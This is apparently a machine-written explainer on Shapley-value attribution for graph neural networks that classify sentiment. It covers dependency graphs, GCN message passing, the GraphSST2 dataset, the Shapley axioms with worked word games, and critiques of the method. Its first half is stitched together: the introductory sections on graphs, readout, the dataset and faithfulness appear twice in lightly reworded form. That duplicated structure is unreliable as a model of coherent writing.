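# Shapley-value attribution for graph neural networks, and why it can undercredit sentiment words

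## How a sentence becomes a graph and a prediction becomes something to divide

Attribution means dividing a model's output among the parts of its input. If a sentiment classifier labels a film review "positive", for example, a user may want to know which words produced that label. An attribution method gives each word a number, which is above zero if the word pushed the prediction towards the label and below zero if it pushed against it. Several methods take their rule for dividing the output from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how a group should share what its members earn together. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

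Dividing a prediction among words gets harder when the classifier is a graph neural network (GNN), a model that updates its representation of each node in a graph using the node's neighbours and then makes a prediction. Here the graph represents a sentence, with grammatical links between some pairs of words. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, argued that the Shapley value suits graphs badly because it ignores those links, and that a plainly positive word can lose credit as a result. Judging that argument requires knowing what the network computes and what quantity is being divided.

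### Words as nodes

A dependency parser is a program that identifies which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. In "a good film", both "a" and "good" depend on "film". The output is usually a tree in which every word except one, the root, depends on exactly one other word, so a sentence of n words has n − 1 links. To turn the tree into a graph for the network, each word becomes a node and each link becomes an edge. Each node also gets a list of numbers that describes its word, normally taken from a language model.

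The tree links some words that are far apart in the sentence. In "the film my brother recommended is good", most parsers link "good" directly to "film", although four words stand between them. The tree also separates some words that a reader might connect.

### Message passing and readout

A GNN works on this graph in rounds, one per layer. In each round every node collects the vectors of its neighbours, mixes them with its own, and puts the result through a small learned transformation. This is message passing. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a common and fairly simple design that Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, use as their illustration, the update for a node u comes to

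$$h'_u = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{w \in N(u)\cup\{u\}} \frac{h_w}{\sqrt{d_u\, d_w}}\Big)$$

where N(u) is the set of u's neighbours, h_w is the current vector at node w, and d_w is the number of neighbours w has, plus one because each node also sends a message to itself. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The square root stops nodes with many neighbours from swamping the rest.

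In the "a good film" example, suppose the links are two-way, W is 1, and each word has a single number instead of a vector: 1 for "good" and 0 for the other two. "Film" has two neighbours, so its d is 3, and the other words have a d of 2. After one round, "good" has 1/√(2×2) = 0.5, "film" has 1/√(3×2), or about 0.41, and "a" has 0. After a second round, "a" has about 0.17, all of which came from "good" through "film". A network with three layers moves information at most three links.

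After a few rounds of message passing, the vector at "film" also contains information from "good", so inspecting that node's final vector doesn't show what the word "film" contributed. To score each input word, an attribution method has to either trace the computation backwards or change the input and measure how the output changes. Shapley-value attribution uses the second approach.

The readout pools all the node vectors into a single vector for the whole graph by taking the average or maximum over nodes in each position. A small final network then turns that vector into one score per class. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the standard arrangement. The softmax then exponentiates the class scores and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Because the readout pools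 every node, whether or not a path connects them, two words that never exchange a message can still affect the prediction jointly.

### The GraphSST2 dataset

Most experiments on sentence graphs use one dataset, GraphSST2. It was introduced in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), for which Yuan, Yu and colleagues converted three collections of labelled text into graphs because they wanted test material that a layman could check by eye, unlike molecules. GraphSST2 comes from SST-2, a set of film-review extracts labelled positive or negative. They ran the Biaffine parser over each extract and kept the direction of each link but discarded its grammatical type, since most GNNs cannot use it. Each word's node features are a 768-number vector from BERT, a 2018 language model. They did not fine-tune BERT on the sentiment labels, reasoning that this might encode the sentiment in the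 word vectors and make the graph unnecessary.

The result is 70,042 graphs: 67,349 for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists a small average size of 10.2 nodes and 9.2 edges, which is consistent with trees, since a tree has one fewer edge than nodes. The table in *GStarX* swaps the two figures, almost certainly by mistake. SST-2 labels phrases as well as whole sentences, so many of the graphs represent only phrases, and some contain just a few words.

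Zhang and colleagues set out to explain a three-layer GCN trained on this data, which represents each node internally with 128 numbers and uses a maximum readout. It labelled 88.08% of the test graphs correctly, in line with the two-layer GNNs in the 2020 survey (87.3% to 90.1%) but below the 91.2% that the survey reports for BERT fine-tuned on the raw text. It is further behind current practice, as *G-Loss* (2026) reports 94.84% on SST-2 for RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, after ordinary fine-tuning. The GCN would be a poor choice for sorting reviews, but it is useful as a test subject because it is small enough to query thousands of times and was trained on inputs that anyone can read.

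GraphSST2 records whether an extract is positive, but not which words a given network relied on to classify it. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) therefore uses pictures of selected sentences instead. Judging those pictures raises the question of what a good explanation should match.

### Faithful to the model, or agreeable to the reader

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that sound right but played no part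 in the forecast.

*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) gives a milder example from sentiment analysis. It introduced GNN-LRP, a method that traces a prediction back along paths through the graph, and applied it to a two-layer GCN trained on film reviews. In one review, the network had counted the name "Hugh Grant" as evidence of a positive opinion and "Sandra Bullock" as evidence of a negative one. A reader asked to underline the words that make the review positive would not underline an actor's name. But if the network used the names, a faithful explanation has to include them, because leaving them out would hide a flaw that users need to see.

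The same work also ran one sentence through two models. A bag-of-words model, which scores words without regard to their neighbours, treated "like" as positive even though "didn't" came just before it. The GCN captured the combination "didn't like". Faithful explanations of the two models must therefore disagree about "like", so a human reader's single interpretation of the phrase cannot be the standard for both.

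Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they could tell from the highlights when to trust the model, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model did.

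Even expert knowledge of the subject can mislead us about what a network uses. Chemists know that a nitro group, one nitrogen atom with two oxygens, tends to make a molecule cause mutations, and researchers have long used that group as the correct answer when they test explanations on a dataset of such molecules. But Zhang and colleagues found that for one molecule, keeping only the oxygen atoms raised their network's predicted probability of "mutagenic" by 0.234 over its value for the whole molecule, while keeping the complete nitro groups raised it by 0.143. The oxygen-only explanation is wrong as chemistry, but it may well describe the network better. This is uncertain because loose oxygen atoms look nothing like the molecules in the training data, and a network's response to strange input is weak evidence about how it handles normal input.

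## How a sentence becomes a graph and a prediction becomes something to divide

In machine learning, attribution means dividing a model's output among the parts of its input. To show which words led a sentiment classifier to label a film review "positive", for example, an attribution method gives each word a score, above zero if the word pushed the prediction towards that label and below zero if it pushed against it. Several methods take their rule for dividing the output from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should share what its members earn together. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

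Dividing a prediction among words gets harder when the classifier is a graph neural network (GNN), a model that updates its representation of each node in a graph using the node's neighbours and then makes a prediction. Here, the nodes are the words of a sentence and the edges are the grammatical links between them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) argued in *GStarX* that the Shapley value suits graphs badly because it ignores these links, and that a plainly positive word can lose credit as a result. To judge this claim, we need to know what the network computes and what is being divided.

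### Words as nodes

A dependency parser finds which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. In "a good film", both "a" and "good" depend on "film". The parser usually produces a tree in which one word is the root and every other word depends directly on exactly one other word, so a sentence of n words has n − 1 links. In the graph, each word is a node and each link is an edge. Each node also has a list of numbers that describes its word, normally taken from a language model.

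The tree can link words that are far apart in the sentence. In "the film my brother recommended is good", most parsers link "good" directly to "film", although four words stand between them. Words that are close together in the sentence can also be several links apart in the tree.

### Message passing and readout

A GNN works on this graph in rounds, one per layer. In each round every node collects the vectors of its neighbours, mixes them with its own, and puts the result through a small learned transformation. This is message passing. The graph convolutional network (GCN) is a common and fairly simple design, and Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, use it as their illustration. Written out for a single node u, its update is

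$$h'_u = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{w \in N(u)\cup\{u\}} \frac{h_w}{\sqrt{d_u\, d_w}}\Big)$$

where N(u) is the set of u's neighbours, h_w is the current vector at node w, and d_w is the number of neighbours w has, plus one because each node also sends a message to itself. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The square root stops nodes with many neighbours from swamping the rest.

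In "a good film", suppose the links are two-way, W is 1, and each word has a single number instead of a vector, starting at 1 for "good" and 0 for the other two. "Film" has two neighbours, so its d is 3, and the other words have a d of 2. After one round, "good" is at 1/√(2×2) = 0.5, "film" is at 1/√(3×2), or about 0.41, and "a" is still at 0. After a second round, "a" is at about 0.17, all of it from "good" by way of "film". Each layer performs one round and moves information one link, so a network with three layers moves it at most three links.

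After a few rounds of message passing, the vector at "film" partly reflects "good", so inspecting it doesn't show what "film" itself contributed. To score each input word, an attribution method has to either trace the computation backwards or, as Shapley-value methods do, change the input and measure how the output changes.

The readout pools all the node vectors into a single vector for the whole graph, for instance by taking the average or maximum over nodes in each position. A small final network turns that vector into one score per class. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) describe this arrangement in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that sum to one. Because the readout pools every node, whether or not a path joins it to the others, two words that never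 exchange a message can still affect the prediction jointly.

### The GraphSST2 dataset

Experiments on sentence graphs often use GraphSST2, one of three collections of labelled text that Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) converted into graphs in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. They wanted test material that a layperson could check by eye, which is not possible with molecules. GraphSST2 comes from SST-2, a set of film-review extracts labelled positive or negative. They ran the Biaffine parser, a neural dependency parser, over each extract and kept the direction of each link but discarded its grammatical type, since most GNNs cannot use it. For node features, they used a 768-number vector for each word from the language model BERT. They did not fine-tune BERT on the sentiment labels because this might add label information to the word vectors and so distort what the network learns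 from the graph.

The result is 70,042 graphs: 67,349 for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. The graphs are small. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists an average of 10.2 nodes and 9.2 edges, which is consistent with trees, since a tree has one fewer edge than nodes. (The table in *GStarX* swaps the two figures, almost certainly by mistake.) SST-2 labels phrases as well as whole sentences, so many of the graphs are fragments, and some hold only a few words.

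The classifier that Zhang and colleagues set out to explain on this data was a three-layer GCN that used 128 numbers per node internally and a maximum readout. It labelled 88.08% of the test graphs correctly, which is in line with the 87.3% to 90.1% range for two-layer GNNs in the 2020 survey. The survey reports 91.2% for BERT after fine-tuning on the raw text, and *G-Loss* (2026) reports 94.84% on SST-2 for RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, after ordinary fine-tuning. Those models are better choices for sorting reviews, but the GCN is useful as a test subject because it takes little compute to query repeatedly and was trained on inputs that anyone can read.

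GraphSST2 records whether an extract is positive, but not which words a given network relied on to classify it. For that reason, *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses pictures of selected sentences instead. Readers can only judge whether a picture looks right to them, and it is not obvious that explanations should be judged that way.

### Faithful to the model, or agreeable to the reader

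Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. It can be either without being the other, and they think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that sound right but played no part in the forecast.

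*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced GNN-LRP, a method that traces a prediction back along paths through the graph, and applied it to a two-layer GCN trained on film reviews. According to the method, the network treated the name "Hugh Grant" in one review as evidence of a positive opinion and "Sandra Bullock" as evidence of a negative one. A reader underlining the words that make a review positive would be unlikely to underline an actor's name. But if the network did use the names, a faithful explanation has to include them, because leaving them out would hide a flaw the user needs to see.

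The same work also compared two models on one sentence. A bag-of-words model, which scores each word separately, scored "like" as positive even though it followed "didn't". The GCN handled the combination correctly. Faithful explanations of the two models must therefore disagree about "like", so a human reader's single interpretation of "didn't like" can't be the standard for both.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and hold that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would be worthless as an account of what the model did.

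Expert knowledge can be a misleading standard for judging explanations of a network. Chemists know that a nitro group, one nitrogen atom with two oxygens, tends to make a molecule cause mutations, and researchers commonly use that group as the correct answer when they test explanations on a dataset of such molecules. For one molecule, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups raised their network's predicted probability of "mutagenic" by 0.234 over its value for the whole molecule. Keeping only the complete nitro groups raised it by 0.143. The oxygen atoms alone may therefore be the better explanation of the network's prediction, even though they make less chemical sense. This is uncertain because loose oxygen atoms look nothing like the molecules in the training data, and a network's response to unfamiliar input is weak evidence of how it handles normal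 input.

A low score for a positive word like "good" is an error only if the network relied on the word more than the score indicates, even if the score looks wrong to a reader. Finding out takes evidence about the network's behaviour, and the natural way to get it is to run the network on parts of the sentence.

### Turning a prediction into a game

In cooperative game theory terms, the words are the players, and a coalition is any subset of them, including the empty set and the whole sentence. The value function v(S) is the score the model gives when only the words in coalition S are present, with v of the empty set equal to 0. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, delete the absent words and their edges from the graph, take the probability of the class the model originally predicted, and subtract the average of that probability over the dataset. There are other ways to make a word absent,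 and the choice, called masking, can change the scores.

The phrase "not bad" gives a two-word example, with invented numbers. Suppose a classifier assigns the phrase and its parts the following probabilities of "positive", and let v be the probability minus 0.5.

| Words present | Probability of "positive" | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.7 | 0.2 |

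The total to divide is 0.2. A word's marginal contribution is the change in v when it joins a coalition. "Bad" contributes −0.4 when it joins the empty coalition and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 when it joins "not".

The simplest way to score a word is to run it through the model alone. "Bad" then scores −0.4 and "not" scores 0, which sum to −0.4, even though the model scores "not bad" as mildly positive. The sum misses the negation, which occurs only when both words are present. A GNN always has this problem when words are scored alone, because a single node has no neighbours to exchange messages with.

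The other obvious method starts from the full phrase and removes one word at a time. Without "bad" the score falls from 0.2 to 0, so "bad" gets 0.2. Without "not" it falls to −0.4, so "not" gets 0.6. These add up to 0.8, four times the 0.2 to be divided. The excess comes from the interaction between the two words, the part of their joint score that neither has separately, which is 0.2 − (−0.4) − 0 = 0.6. Removing words one at a time counts this interaction twice, once in full for each word, while scoring words alone leaves it out.

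Removal can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose "wonderful" and "moving" each score 0.4 alone and 0.4 together, because either is enough to produce the positive prediction. Removing one changes nothing while the other remains, so both words get zero credit. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem in general terms: some contributions show up only when two nodes are missing at once. A maximum readout illustrates this, since each position in the pooled vector keeps only the largest number any word supplies, and the second largest has no effect until the largest is removed.

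Both methods correctly measure a word's marginal contribution, one against an empty sentence and the other against a full one. Longer sentences have many coalitions between these two extremes. In a ten-word sentence, each word can join 512 coalitions of the other nine. The Shapley value is a rule for averaging those 512 marginal contributions into a single score.

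## The Shapley value and the axioms behind it

A word's Shapley value is the average change in v when that word joins the coalition, taken over every order in which the sentence's words can be added to an empty coalition. The words keep their places in the sentence and in the graph, whatever order they join in. "Not bad" has only two orders. When "not" joins first, it contributes 0 and "bad" then contributes 0.2. When "bad" joins first, it contributes −0.4 and "not" then contributes 0.6. Averaging gives "bad" a score of −0.1 and "not" a score of 0.3. These scores add up to the phrase's 0.2 and count the interaction once.

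### From orders to coalitions

A sentence with a set N of n words has n! orders. Write P for the set of words that join before word i in a given order π. The Shapley value of i is then

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

Many orders give the same marginal contribution, because v depends on which words are present and not on the sequence in which they joined. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, spell out the counting. The members of a coalition S can join in |S|! sequences, and the words that come after i can join in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences, so S is the set of earlier words in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders. Grouping the orders this way gives the second form:

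$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

For a ten-word sentence, this replaces 3,628,800 orders with 512 coalitions per word. The other nine words can form coalitions of ten sizes, from 0 to 9, and each size gets a total weight of one tenth, split equally among the coalitions of that size. The empty coalition and the coalition of all nine other words are the only ones of their size, so each gets a full tenth, while each of the 126 coalitions of four words gets 1/1260. A word's score on its own and the effect of removing it from the full sentence therefore get a fifth of the weight together, and its effects in partial sentences get the rest.

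### A three-word game

A three-word example shows how a positive word can lose credit. The numbers below are made up for a hypothetical classifier that scores "good" as positive and "bad" as negative, handles "not bad" correctly, and gives a negative score when only "good" and "not" are present.

| Words present | v |
|---|---|
| "good" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | −0.4 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "good", "bad" | 0 |
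| "bad", "not" | 0.2 |
| "good", "not" | −0.3 |
| all three | 0.5 |

There are six orders. Each row shows what the three words contribute as they join.

| Order of joining | "good" | "bad" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, bad, not | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| good, not, bad | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| bad, good, not | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| bad, not, good | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| not, good, bad | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
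| not, bad, good | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The coalition form gives the same answer with less work. The Shapley value of "good" is 1/3 × 0.4 (joining no other word) + 1/6 × 0.4 (joining "bad") + 1/6 × −0.3 (joining "not") + 1/3 × 0.3 (joining both) = 0.25.

"Bad" has a positive Shapley value because in two of the orders it joins after "good" and "not" and raises the score from −0.3 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.8 each time. Simpler measures give conflicting rankings. Scoring each word on its own ranks them "good", "not", "bad". Removing each word from the full set gives the opposite ranking, since it lowers the score by 0.3 for "good", 0.5 for "not" and 0.8 for "bad". The Shapley ranking matches the one for words on their own here, but with other numbers it might not.

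Now make the classifier react more strongly to "good" and "not" together, and leave the other six values as they are.

| v("good", "not") | "good" | "bad" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| −0.9 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Each 0.3 drop in the score for "not" and "good" together lowers the Shapley value of "good" by 0.05 and raises that of "bad" by 0.10. "Good" loses value because it is sometimes added after "not" and produces the low score. "Bad" gains value because it is sometimes added after both words and raises the score again. The two values are equal when the score for the pair is −0.6, and at −0.9 the value of "bad" is twice that of "good".

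Reduced credit doesn't always change the ranking. As v falls toward −0.6, "good" still ranks first, though by a shrinking margin. "Good" and "bad" tie at −0.6, and below that "bad" moves ahead. Whether v can get that low depends on what it measures. Zhang and colleagues use a probability minus a constant, so no two coalitions can differ by more than 1, and if the full set scores 0.5, no coalition can score below −0.5. With the other values fixed, "good" would then always stay ahead of "bad". A reversal in this game needs a score without such limits, such as the class score before the softmax, which Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) divide in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*.

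### Four axioms and one rule

Averaging over all orders is one of many possible rules. The usual argument for it is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, at once.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the value of the full set:

$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)$$

Efficiency means that the word scores account for the whole gap between the prediction and the baseline. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, regard it as the critical axiom for explaining models, because it ties the scores to the quantity the user asked about. But it doesn't narrow the choice of scores much, because the scores from any single order of adding the words also satisfy it. For example, the order "good", "bad", "not" gives 0.4, −0.4 and 0.5, which also sum to 0.5.

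Symmetry requires two words, i and j, to receive equal credit if swapping one for the other never changes a coalition's value. Formally, if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S containing neither, then φ_i = φ_j. Two real words will almost never meet this condition exactly, so the axiom rarely settles a comparison directly. In practice, it prevents a rule from giving interchangeable words different credit because of anything else, including their positions in the graph.

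The null player axiom gives a word a score of zero if adding it to a set of other words never changes the set's value. In symbols, if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φ_i = 0. In a graph network, a word that carries no information of its own can still earn a score, because deleting it can change the messages between other words. In the "a good film" example, "a" started at 0 and had nothing to pass on. Deleting it leaves "film" with one neighbour instead of two, and the message from "good" to "film" rises from 0.41 to 0.5.

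Additivity says that if two games have the same players, the scores for their sum are the sums of their scores:

$$\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$$

If an application adds the outputs of two classifiers, a user can explain each one and add the explanations.

The proof that these four axioms allow only one rule is short. It starts with a game that is worth c when every word in a group T is present and 0 otherwise. With c = 1, game theorists call this a unanimity game. Words outside T never change the value, so they get 0. Words inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores. The scores must sum to c, so each word in T gets c divided by the size of T. As Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018) explain in *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, every game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of such games, one for each non-empty group. Additivity then fixes the scores for every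 game. The Shapley formula meets all four axioms (for instance, the contributions in any one order add up to v(N)), so it is the only rule that does.

We can split the three-word game into an amount for each group of words. A single word's amount is its own value. A larger group's amount, called its interaction, is the group's value minus the amounts of all the smaller groups inside it. The interaction of "bad" and "not" is 0.6, as in the two-word example.

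| Group | Amount to share | "good" | "bad" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.4 | 0.4 | | |
| "bad" | −0.4 | | −0.4 | |
| "not" | 0 | | | 0 |
| "good", "bad" | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| "bad", "not" | 0.6 | | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "good", "not" | −0.7 | −0.35 | | −0.35 |
| all three | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The credit for "good" is 0.4 for the word on its own, minus 0.35 for its half of the interaction with "not", plus 0.2 for its third of the interaction among all three words.

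Additivity is also the axiom that critics like least. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, a rule could give null players nothing and split the total equally among everyone else. That rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, but it would give every word in the three-word game 0.167, which is useless as an explanation.

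The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. Tarkowski and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Young, who replaced both additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that if a word's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its score is at least as large too. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry. Strong monotonicity is a natural requirement when comparing explanations of two models, so rejecting additivity is not enough to reject the Shapley value.

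### Where the graph comes in, and where it doesn't

Suppose the parser links "good" to "bad" and "bad" to "not", but does not link "good" to "not". The weights on the marginal contributions of "good" are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for {"bad"}, 1/6 for {"not"} and 1/3 for {"bad", "not"}. {"bad"} and {"not"} get the same weight, even though "bad" is a neighbour of "good" and "not" is two links away. If "good" were linked to "not" instead of "bad", the weights would stay the same, because they depend only on |S| and n. Zhang and colleagues object to this, arguing that a word's marginal contribution should carry no weight when the word joins a coalition it has no connection to.

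But the graph can still affect the scores through v, since the network uses the edges whenever it runs on part of a sentence. Muschalik and colleagues worked out the limits of this effect when absent words stay in the graph as blanks. In a network with ℓ layers, a node's final vector can depend only on words within ℓ links of it. If the readout and the output layer are both linear, a group of words therefore has zero interaction unless some node lies within ℓ links of all of them. In such a network, two words that are far enough apart in the graph have no joint effect to share, even though the Shapley weights treat them like any other pair.

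The result does not apply to the network that Zhang and colleagues explain, because its maximum readout is not linear. Muschalik and colleagues also found that networks with deeper readouts have interactions between distant nodes. So "good" can have a large negative interaction with a word it is not linked to, and the Shapley value will assign half of that interaction to "good".

The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, but this leaves the ranking in the three-word game unchanged. It gives 0.20 to "good", 0.10 to "not" and 0.05 to "bad", and these scores sum to 0.35 instead of 0.5. According to Tarkowski and colleagues, the Shapley value is the only efficient rule among those that average marginal contributions with weights based on coalition size alone. An efficient average that uses the structure of the sentence therefore has to weight coalitions of the same size differently.

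The Owen value does this by taking a grouping of the players as an extra input and using only the orders in which each group joins as a block. If "not" and "bad" form one group, four of the six orders remain. The value for "good" rises to 0.35, while "bad" gets 0.05 and "not" gets 0.10. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) note in *Dimensions of Power* that the Owen value violates symmetry, because two players with identical effects on v can belong to different groups. Any alternative to the Shapley value must break at least one of the four axioms on some game, and symmetry is a reasonable one to give up if the attribution should depend on the graph.

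### Do the axioms guarantee a useful ranking?

Shapley's axioms are about dividing a payoff fairly, which is a separate question from whether the division also shows which inputs matter most. In a fairly large literature, critics argue that it does not.

Some of the criticism concerns what Shapley values mean. *Feature Importance* (2023) raises the question of what a user should conclude from a value of 7.2. The 0.25 that "good" receives in the three-word game is similarly unclear, since it matches none of the word's marginal contributions (0.4, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.3) and doesn't predict the effect of deleting the word. A score of zero can also mislead. Naudot and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the first player alone is worth 1, the other two together are worth 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. All three Shapley values are zero, although removing the first player from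 the full set changes v from 0 to 1. They also prove that the sign of a score always matches the effect of removal if adding players always increases v, but this condition fails for sentiment classifiers because words like "bad" can lower v.

Kumar and colleagues object to the equal split of interactions. They consider a model that multiplies together independent inputs, each with an average of zero. If any input is unknown, the expected output is zero, so the whole prediction is one interaction among all the inputs. Each input gets the same score, even if one is a hundred times larger than the rest. Likewise, each word in "not bad" gets half of the interaction, though many readers would credit the reversal to "not". The values of v don't determine which view is right, because they show only that the effect needs both words.

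Keeping the top-ranked words can also give a worse set when some words can stand in for each other. In the earlier example, "wonderful" and "moving" are each worth 0.4 alone and 0.4 together. If we add "brisk", which contributes 0.1 whatever other words are present, the Shapley values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The top two words are then "wonderful" and "moving", worth 0.4, although "wonderful" and "brisk" would be worth 0.5. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, used toy examples to show that the axioms can work against choosing a good set of features. Papillon and Miolane (2026), in *TopoSHAP*, cite that warning and choose which parts of a network to keep without using the Shapley ranking. They remove parts one at a time according to how accurate the network is without them, then fully train and compare the shortlisted designs. The warning also applies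 to the method of Zhang and colleagues, which turns scores into an explanation by keeping the highest-scoring words. Replacing the Shapley value with another set of single-word scores does not remove the risk.

Some critics compare Shapley values with logical relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a small decision tree with three features and an input for which the first feature's value alone guarantees an output of 1. If v(S) is the average output when the features in S are fixed at their input values, the first feature scores 0, the second about 0.08 and the third −0.5, so the only relevant feature gets no credit. The first feature scores 0 because its effects cancel. Fixing it lowers the average output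 from about 1.42 to 1 when nothing else is fixed, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 when the third feature is already fixed. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for true-or-false functions with any number of variables, though it leaves open how common they are.

One possible defence of Shapley values is that they measure something different from logical relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that no meaning attached to such scores could keep them from misleading people. That claim is too strong, because the −0.5 correctly reflects that the third feature's value tends to lower the average output. However, the score does not help someone who wants to know what guaranteed this prediction.

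A better reply, which the critics themselves now make, is that the flaws come from the value function v and not from the Shapley formula. Létoffé and colleagues take this view, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of v. In the decision tree, suppose v(S) is 1 when the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The same formula then gives the first feature 1 and the others 0. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue more generally that the axioms govern only how a rule combines the coalition values, and that no rule can correct a badly chosen v.

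The reply works for the decision tree, but it also weakens the case for the Shapley value, because the axioms don't help with the choice that now seems to matter most. Nor does it deal with "wonderful", "moving" and "brisk", where nothing was wrong with v. Sometimes changing the rule helps. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a model that adds two inputs and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. When the Shapley value is used to divide up the variance of the output, the ignored input's share grows with the correlation, reaching 0.16 at a correlation of 0.8. A different rule with the same value function gives it zero.

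*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggested another cause, that the formula counts sets of features that an explanation should not allow. The complaint about graphs is similar, and for Zhang and colleagues, {"good", "not"} is such a set. One remedy, the Myerson value, rescores that set and keeps the Shapley formula. The HN value instead changes how gains spread between neighbours. Both still start from the network's scores for partial sentences, which depend on how the absent words are masked.

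## Setting up the calculation and estimating the scores

Calculating Shapley values requires first choosing what counts as a player, which model output to divide among the players, and how to make a player absent. The Shapley axioms don't determine any of these choices, and each can change which word ranks first.

### Words, links or phrases as players

The words are the obvious players for measuring how much "good" contributed, and Zhang and colleagues use them. *GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) uses the edges instead, on the grounds that they explain a graph more naturally and in finer detail. Removing an edge stops its two nodes from exchanging messages. GNNShap explains predictions about single nodes in large networks, and using edges as players suits sentences less well. With every edge removed, the readout still pools the words, so the edge scores divide only what the edges add to the unconnected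 words. In "not bad", the single edge would get the whole difference between the network's output for the connected phrase and its output for the two unconnected words. That score shows whether the network uses the edge, but it doesn't measure what "bad" contributed.

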